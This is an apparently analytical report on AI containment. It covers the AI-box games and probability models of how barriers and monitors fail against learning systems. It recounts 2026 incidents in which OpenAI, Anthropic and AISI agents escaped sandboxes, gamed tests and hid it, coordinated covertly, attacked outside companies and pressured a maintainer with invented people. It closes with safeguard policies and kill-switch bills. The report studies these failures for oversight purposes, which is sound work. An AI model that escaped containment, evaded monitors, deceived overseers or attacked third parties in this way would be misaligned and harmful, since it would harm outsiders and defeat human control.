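This principle is often a better guide to design than to testing. Nobody yet knows how to make a capable system welcome being switched off. Developers also cannot directly see what a trained network is trying to achieve, so they have to test some systems without knowing whether the principle holds. Yudkowsky's precautionary wall is most useful in those tests. He and Babcock's group would both build it, and they differ mainly over how surprised they would be if the system probed it.

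### The gatekeeper who can always say no

Yudkowsky is also known for a role-play he proposed in the early 2000s, after people on a mailing list told him that a superintelligence in a box would be no danger because its keeper could refuse to let it out. He would play the AI system and try to persuade another player, the gatekeeper, to release him. The gatekeeper had to talk to him by text for at least two hours, but could resolve beforehand never to give in and needed no reason to refuse. If Yudkowsky failed, he would pay the gatekeeper.

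Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and against David McFadzean that July for $20, and both let him out. He later played three more games for much larger sums, winning one and losing two. *AI-Box Experiment*, a short history of the games, gives the total as three wins for the AI side and two for the gatekeepers. The players had agreed to reveal only the result, so nobody else knows what he said.

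*Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky's later essay on the games, quotes some disbelieving reactions, including one from a reader who said he could type "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. Others have suspected that the players colluded. Yudkowsky's two defeats are some evidence against that, since he would probably have kept the larger stakes if he had been arranging the results.

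The games are poor measurements. With three wins in five, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%. The gatekeepers volunteered, knew that nothing real would escape, and may have found it interesting to lose. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the arguments that persuaded them would also work on someone guarding a real system. A player called Tuxedage later tried the AI's role, with similar results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported persuading one gatekeeper. Suspecting that this victory might be luck, Tuxedage then played against the two highest bidders and reported in *AI Box Experiment Update #3* that both held out.

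Even so, the games refute the confident claim that prompted them, because some people who expected to refuse gave in to an ordinary human within a few hours. A real gatekeeper would have to hold out for months against a system that might be more persuasive, but would also have help. A laboratory can require several people to agree before it releases anything, or employ guards who cannot open the box, as in BoMAI's design. The games are an argument against letting one person both talk to the system and release it. One gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out still supported boxes where they make sense, which is a reasonable conclusion.

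### A million attempts

Suppose that a container has three barriers, that each fails against 1% of attempts, and that the failures are independent. An attempt gets through all three with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. For *n* attempts, each with a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a million attempts, this comes to about 63%. A popular AI model carries out far more than a million tasks a day. Nearly all are harmless, but a fault that appeared in a small share of them could still produce many attempts.

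The calculation underestimates the risk if the barriers share a weakness. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 exploits a flaw that affects all three, such as a bug in software they share. The chance of a breach on each attempt then rises about a hundredfold, and adding a fourth barrier built on the same software would hardly reduce it.

The estimate is even more optimistic if the system learns. A system that remembers how it got past each barrier does not have to get past all three in a single attempt. It needs about 100 attempts per barrier on average, or 300 in all, instead of a million.

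| Attempts | Independent barriers | With a shared flaw | System that keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 64% | Practically certain |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Practically certain | Practically certain |

A fourth independent barrier would raise the average number of attempts from 300 to 400 for the learner, and from a million to a hundred million for a system without a memory. Extra barriers therefore add far less protection against a system that learns, unless its operators erase what it has learned or change the barriers between attempts.

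Suppose instead that monitors catch some of the failed attempts, and that the keepers shut the system down after the first catch. The system then has to get past each barrier before it is caught. If monitors catch 10% of failures, its chance of getting past one barrier in time is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, and its chance of getting past all three is the cube of that, or about 0.08%.

| Share of failed attempts that monitors catch | Chance of passing all three barriers |
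|---|---|
| None | Certain in the end |
| 1% | 13% |
| 10% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 0.0008% |

Keepers may need to catch only one of the system's failed escape attempts, even though the system may need only one gap to get out. Even a monitor that misses nine failures in ten helps far more here than another barrier. But the benefit depends on what the keepers do after an alarm. If they restart the same system behind the same barriers each time, the chance of a breach rises back above 50% within a thousand restarts.

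The percentages are invented, and real barriers do not fail at random. A locked door with no weakness will stay shut through a million pushes, but one with a faulty latch may open for anyone who turns the handle a certain way. Repetition helps the system only by giving it more chances to find a weakness that is already there. A capable system could also study the barriers without testing them and then make a single attempt, leaving no earlier failures for the monitors to detect.

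### Can a wall have no gap?

Some tasks are impossible at any level of intelligence. No player can win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Similarly, a codebreaker cannot read a message properly encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so thinking harder cannot reveal which one the sender wrote.

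This reply is correct, and it refutes the idea that a superintelligence could escape from anything merely by being clever. But it holds only if people make and use the pads properly. During the Second World War, Soviet staff producing one-time pads issued some of them twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of thousands of messages, even though the mathematics behind the pads was sound.

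Builders of an AI container need to know that no gap remains. Babcock and colleagues searched for known flaws in ordinary sandboxes, and what they found gave little reason for confidence. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, although it also had no active defenders. Formal proof can give more assurance for small pieces of software, as CSER notes, but it covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that a program never opens a network connection doesn't prevent a technician from plugging in the wrong disk.

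Builders can reduce this problem by making the container simpler. A person can inspect every cable leaving a room, but not every line of an operating system. The argument that a more capable system can search for escape routes more widely than its builders is strongest against complicated containers with many legitimate openings, which useful agents need. It is much weaker against a machine that doesn't need to be connected to anything.

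### Defenders with AI of their own

People guarding a superintelligence could use other AI systems to look for gaps in the containment before the superintelligence finds them. They would also have advantages that an ordinary defender lacks, because they own the building, can read the source code of every barrier, and can stop the contained system while they make repairs.

Whether a container can hold a more capable system depends on how many flaws remain in it. Suppose a container has 200 flaws, the defenders find 95% of them, and the contained system has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the other ten. The system then has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of finding at least one. If the defenders find all but one, that chance falls to 20%. Most of the protection comes from finding the last few flaws, so a defence that has removed nearly all of them can still be close to useless.

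The example treats the two searches as unrelated, which may be unfair to the defenders. If they search with a system much like the contained one, it will tend to find the same flaws. But if the contained system might hide what it knows, so might the similar system searching for flaws. A weaker system would be easier to trust, but it would miss more. A cartoon in the first version of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper illustrates the problem. The builders cannot make anything more powerful than system number 4, so they will "just have to take its word for it".

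Defenders are in the best position when a weaker system can check a stronger one's work. Confirming that a flaw is real is often easier than discovering it, so a defender can safely accept a list of flaws even from a system it does not trust, but not that system's assurance that the list is complete.

### Holding long enough

A container that must eventually fail may still last long enough for a test. A week-long test needs containment for only a week, and the fewer attempts a system can make in that time, the less the 63% matters. Yampolskiy describes capability control as temporary, but that is no objection to using it for short tests.

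Calendar time, though, is the wrong measure for a fast system. A week outside would give Vinge's prisoner about 19,000 years, and Aguirre's company nearly a year. The keepers need to limit how much computing the system does, as the step counter in Melo and colleagues' design would. They also need to wipe its memory after each test. Otherwise a hundred short tests add up to one long one, because the system can use what it learned in earlier tests.

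A limited period is harder to arrange for a product, because customers who pay for an agent want it to keep running and remember their work. A developer would struggle to sell a model that it wiped every week. The reply therefore supports containing a new system during research much better than it supports relying on containment after release.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more capability leads to unlimited power. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people gained theirs mostly through tools and institutions rather than better brains. An AI system with no money, access or legal authority would have little power, however well it reasoned. They also expect AI to have only a small advantage over trained people at forecasting and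 persuasion, because luck and other people's choices limit what even perfect reasoning can achieve.

If they are right about persuasion, the gatekeeper is safer than Yudkowsky's games suggest. Those games are too weak as evidence to prove them wrong. Their argument is less reassuring about software, because attacking a computer network is much closer to solving a puzzle with a definite solution, and a system can try that solution without first persuading anyone.

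Narayanan and Kapoor recommend familiar engineering controls, such as giving each system only the access its task requires and fitting circuit breakers that cut it off when something goes wrong. Their case for relying on these forms of containment assumes that people will be slow to hand over more access, which they expect because mistakes can have serious consequences and organisations that depend on safety adopt new technology cautiously. Aguirre expects the reverse, because he thinks companies that delegate more to their systems will outcompete those that wait for human approval. People would then keep giving the system more access, so it would not have to break out of its containment.

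## What happened when AI developers' containment was tested in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of these tests were hacking exercises, and the testers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards against misuse to find out how much the models could do. OpenAI had blocked internet access, but its agents got past the block. Anthropic believed its exercises ran offline, but they were connected to the internet by mistake. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

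### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing several models on a set of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running on this model left their sandboxes and searched other companies' computers for answers. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. There they ran programs on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

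Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation non-profit METR, told a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Roughly 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, and he called the attack an offshoot of that larger effort.

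The agents' attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their exercise but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The people who led the response the next day did not know about the message board, so they repaired the faults they could see and let the tests resume. OpenAI finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, and agents were back online the same day. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had found an intrusion. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. That same day, agents gained administrator control of one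 of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### Two pauses and a second escape

OpenAI quarantined the research model's parameters and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also begun rebuilding its research systems so that a breach of one part would not by itself give an agent access to the internet.

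OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before July it had concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, which left some tests with tools unmonitored. It now required monitoring for all training and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing needed to run them. If an alert indicated a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

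On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task in a training sandbox reached the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert counted as serious, that was five times as long as the August rule allowed.

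The questions to a chatbot did little damage compared with the attack on Hugging Face, and the incident matters mainly as a test of the August repairs. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) concludes that the repairs were insufficient and quotes OpenAI's admission of "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The company stopped all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training this model. The lapse may have been larger. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to Kahn's questions about this.

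By then OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. OpenAI had been slow to disclose at least one incident. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that the company kept quiet about agents taking over a wiki page while it dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group asked for a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers and did not seek money. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Meanwhile, lawmakers proposed bills on shutdown switches.

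OpenAI has since resumed frontier training without live internet access and with the automatic halt and 35-second stop described in its November account. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better for a developer's own testers to find such gaps than for a model in training to find them, but the results show that the rebuilt containment still had gaps.

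### Connected by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a batch that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

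Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reports that this wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The six runs among 141,006 do not give a rate of misbehaviour, because Anthropic had selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and nobody has published how many did.

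One outside partner had built all the exercises. In each, the model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the setup had left the connection open. Each of the seven runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This happened over four runs.
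- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders, but stopped when it realised that they were real.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers replayed parts of its run with clearer evidence, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most replays. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. The model was much less likely to proceed when it saw hints that nobody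 had authorised the attack.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and gave METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. It also set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, and added monitors that can block actions during a test. When tested on the incidents, these monitors reliably caught the misconduct.

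### Internet access by choice

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test and refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

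On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of AISI's machines. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The activity had already gone on for about three days because AISI had no monitor built to watch the test itself.

The agents did not break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. They had internet access so that they could download tools, but nobody had told them what else they could or could not do with it. OpenAI notes this lack of instruction as a possible contributing cause. A setup mistake in some runs also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution, but the agent sometimes misbehaved in runs without the mistake, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

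AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access. It is also adding finer network controls and monitors that can block an action as it happens.

### Defeated, missing and left open

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's mistaken connection from AISI's deliberate one. The incidents are evidence about different parts of the cage argument.

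| Incident | State of the barrier | How long the activity lasted or went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents defeated it | Nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert |
| OpenAI, September | An agent defeated it, and the automatic stop failed | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Missing by mistake | Up to seven months before anyone found the records |
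| AISI, July | Left open by choice | About three days |

The failures of OpenAI's barriers bear on the claim that old limits will hold a stronger system. The clearest evidence comes from a smaller incident that OpenAI described in July, in a passage quoted by the blog thezvi. A model tried to publish its results on a public website, but a sandbox blocked it. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle, but this one kept trying for an hour and got through. The earlier models had stayed contained because they stopped trying sooner, so a developer would have been wrong to treat their record as a measure of the sandbox's strength.

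The message board made matters worse because it gave roughly 1,200 agents something like a shared memory. An agent could start from what others had discovered, and resetting each agent between tests does not erase notes stored elsewhere. OpenAI's rebuild in July erased the board, but the agents soon made another.

Anthropic's incidents don't show how strong a barrier has to be, because there was no barrier. They do support a strict version of the claim that containment should come before capability. The plan for each exercise included isolation, which would be enough if developers only had to think of containment first. But somebody also has to check that the containment is working before the test starts, which the owners of the leaking pipe at Pirbright failed to do. The written assurance that the model was offline was no substitute for that check, and it may have done harm, because it gave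 the model a reason to treat real victims as pretend ones.

AISI had judged that realistic tests were worth the risk of an open connection. That may well have been right for weaker models, but AISI admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Decisions about containment can therefore become outdated, as barriers can. With the connection open, the people outside had only the models' trained-in limits and their own caution to protect them. The limits failed in ten runs, and AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow. In October AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, which is the claim of means.

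### The pattern across the industry

Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta has disclosed that its models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Järviniemi and colleagues found less prominent versions of Mythos 5's faults in other companies' models.

METR had warned of something like this before July. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing. A few weeks later, OpenAI's agents did roughly that. The written evidence in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent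 incidents* (2026) therefore covers industry-wide patterns as well as Hugging Face.

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who has looked for them. Anthropic found its first three only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, and its fourth because METR needed the transcripts. A company that had never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than Anthropic or OpenAI. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim said that policymakers cannot know the full scale of the problem when many incidents may never become public.

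### Outgrown containment or poor engineering?

Many security specialists see familiar problems in these incidents. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the Hugging Face attack was more about containment than about the attacker, and that 30-year-old cybersecurity fundamentals still decide the outcome. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. One expert, Woodward, told Scientific American that the agent had not invented a wholly new hacking method, though it was unusual in how it combined weaknesses and kept going. He thought letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless".

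A good deal of evidence suggests that these containment failures were faults a competent engineer could find and correct. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as planned. At OpenAI, one team saw the warning signs six weeks before the people who needed them, and the monitoring did not cover the tests that went wrong. In September, the stop mechanism failed even though the alert had worked. Some of the corrections seem to work. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misconduct by an internal model with new safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of it and missed only minor actions.

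Another interpretation is that capable systems are outgrowing their containment. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and says its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to find and exploit weaknesses across several systems if safeguards are inadequate. The repairs made in early July failed within hours of the rebuilt service coming online, and another escape came about a month after the August repairs. The weaknesses may have been ordinary, but similar ones had existed for years and models had made little use of them.

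Poor engineering explains why the containment had gaps, and growing capability explains why those gaps began to matter. Anthropic's case was mostly an engineering failure, although the company's later analysis showed that the models' dispositions were also at fault. Both explanations apply to AISI's case, because an open connection was tolerable until the models changed. The evidence that models outgrew their containment is strongest at OpenAI, where the agents had to overcome a barrier. But neither the July nor the September sandbox was airgapped, so the incidents are poor evidence for the theoretical claim that a sufficiently capable system can escape any containment.

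Whether the faults can be repaired also depends partly on speed. Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the senators in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that the group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand members. He expects companies that automate their research to have groups hundreds of times larger. The table below uses the delays of 20 September to show how much combined working time different numbers of agents would have had before the stop. The last column keeps the 15 minutes between the agent's first success and a human acknowledgement that day, but assumes that staff then order the stop immediately and that the new 35-second stop works.

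| Agents at large | With September's delays | With the 35-second stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
| 700 | 79 days | 8 days |
| 100,000 | 31 years | 3 years |

The faster stop cuts the time by about nine tenths, a real improvement achieved through ordinary engineering. Nearly all the remaining time is the wait before anyone gives the order, so an even faster switch would barely help. OpenAI's automatic halt could shorten that wait by removing the need for a human order, provided that the monitor detects the breach and the halt works, unlike in September. But if the number of agents grows a hundredfold, the total wait must become a hundred times shorter to keep exposure the same.

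The best test of the two readings is whether offline training keeps containing models as they get stronger. If it works for several generations, the failures of 2026 will look like the result of careless network connections. If each generation finds a new way out, the better explanation will be that models outgrow their containment. OpenAI has trained models offline only since the autumn, and a clean record so far would be weak evidence, because Anthropic took seven months to discover what one of its models had done in January.

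## Do developers and governments put safeguards in place before capabilities arrive?

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to keep their safeguards ahead of their models. These are threshold commitments, in which a developer promises to have stated safeguards in place before a system reaches a stated level of capability, or before anyone uses it at that level. The breaches of 2026 therefore happened at companies that had already accepted much of the case for building containment before capability.

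A developer that commits to putting safeguards in place before capabilities arrive names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and the safeguard it requires. The developer then tests its models for that capability as they improve. If a model comes close, the developer has to get the safeguard working before going further, or stop. Going further may mean releasing the model or continuing to train it. A rule that applies only at release cannot put containment before capability, because the model has had the capability since training.

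Tests also have to give enough warning for someone to act. In its first policy, Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and keep a sixfold buffer, so that a model that had just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still be below the dangerous level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives ninefold growth a year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months (log 6 / log 9 = 0.82 years). If each year brought two years' worth of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the buffer would last about five months. In either case, a developer that needs a year to build a safeguard has to start before the tests give warning.

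### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment closely follows the principle of building containment before capability.

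The second version of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the promise "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" but loosened how that promise was checked. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It stopped requiring a sixfold buffer because nobody could say with confidence how large the buffer should be. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

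In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists some lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. These were small failures, and the public knows about them only because Anthropic reported them.

Two changes in 2025 affected preparation more directly. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. On 14 May, it stopped requiring its third-level security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the third level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. The commitment therefore led Anthropic to have safeguards in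 place by the day of release, although it had relaxed one of them the week before.

The third version, in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

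- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

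A close race against careless rivals fits neither description, though a promise to stop would matter most in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so, but any company has that freedom without a policy.

The newer versions are stricter about disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and show the full text to at least 200 employees. It must also obtain an outside review if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits a great deal. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to demand an outside review at any time. It had not yet done so when the August report came out, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026,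 kept this structure.

### Critical during development

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, summarises it as limiting the deployment or development of models according to their risk. Under the framework, OpenAI would not release a model that still scored High after safeguards, or further develop one that still scored Critical.

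In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to set different deadlines for safeguards at two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm. If a model reaches that level while still under development, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

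This commitment matters because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It covers more of training than anything Anthropic now promises unconditionally. But it takes effect when a model reaches the Critical level, so the capability can still arrive before the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision on whether safeguards are sufficient, after an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own promise depend on competitors.

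### The first Critical alarm

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that the latest test results for Astra, an unreleased model, were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical capability in hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High at most.

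OpenAI said it was already monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and that staff would review and interrupt risky activity. It was still "implementing" isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and better protection for the model's parameters, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and testing met its strictest standard but that a significant number of jobs remained paused until it could move them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment work first.

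OpenAI had therefore built a model that might be Critical before it had finished the containment required at that level. To its credit, it acted the day after reaching its conclusion, without waiting for proof, and the pauses caused what it called great cost and delay. The commitment prompted OpenAI to act, but it had not got the safeguards built on time. The action also came late, since other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier.

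About a week before the Astra announcement, OpenAI had reorganised the staff responsible for such decisions. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for subjects such as biology and hacking to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget corrected its earlier story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), writing that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

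The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that nobody disputes that the work was divided by subject. The disagreement is mostly about whether the people doing it are still a team. Specialists who sit with the engineers may find problems sooner, and a central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. But a model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving itself may be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude alone. OpenAI has not said who made the August decision, so outsiders cannot judge whether the new arrangement helped.

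In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it then had to a team working on the control of AI systems smarter than people. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of the pledge.

Suleyman has promised, without setting a numerical threshold, to halt any Microsoft system that could run away from its makers. On paper, this is stricter than either company's policy because it makes no exception for competitors. But he has not said how Microsoft would recognise such a system, and the evidence might appear only after it had begun to run away.

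### Low risk, mainly because of low capability

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The argument for this rating has eight claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, and later ones concern the models' dispositions and the safeguards around them. In the worst case, where a model is severely misaligned in nearly every situation and nobody knows it, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

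METR's reviewers gave the safeguards less credit than Anthropic did. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

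Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion still matters to anyone who wants containment first. If the low rating depends mostly on limited capability, Anthropic has to strengthen its safeguards before the next large gain in capability, and today's rating is little evidence that it will.

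The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, which are filters that screen requests and answers to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that the company had failed to notice the gap and revised its past risk rating once it found out. Like the drains at Pirbright, the filters existed before the models that needed them, but they still had to be checked continually.

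An early warning threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the one for automated research. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of very low risk. In November, with much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

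### Bills, orders and an accord

Governments have mostly responded to the incidents of 2026 by proposing ways to switch AI systems off. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Senator John Kennedy proposed a rival bill that would let the companies control the switch, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

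In September, companies made voluntary promises in an accord with President Trump. On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines, which apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Measure | What it provides for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary could order a dangerous system slowed or shut down | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
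| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies would hold the shutdown switch | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| California order, September 2026 | Work on a kill switch, with regular checks | State officials |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Nobody legally; six companies have agreed to the deadlines |

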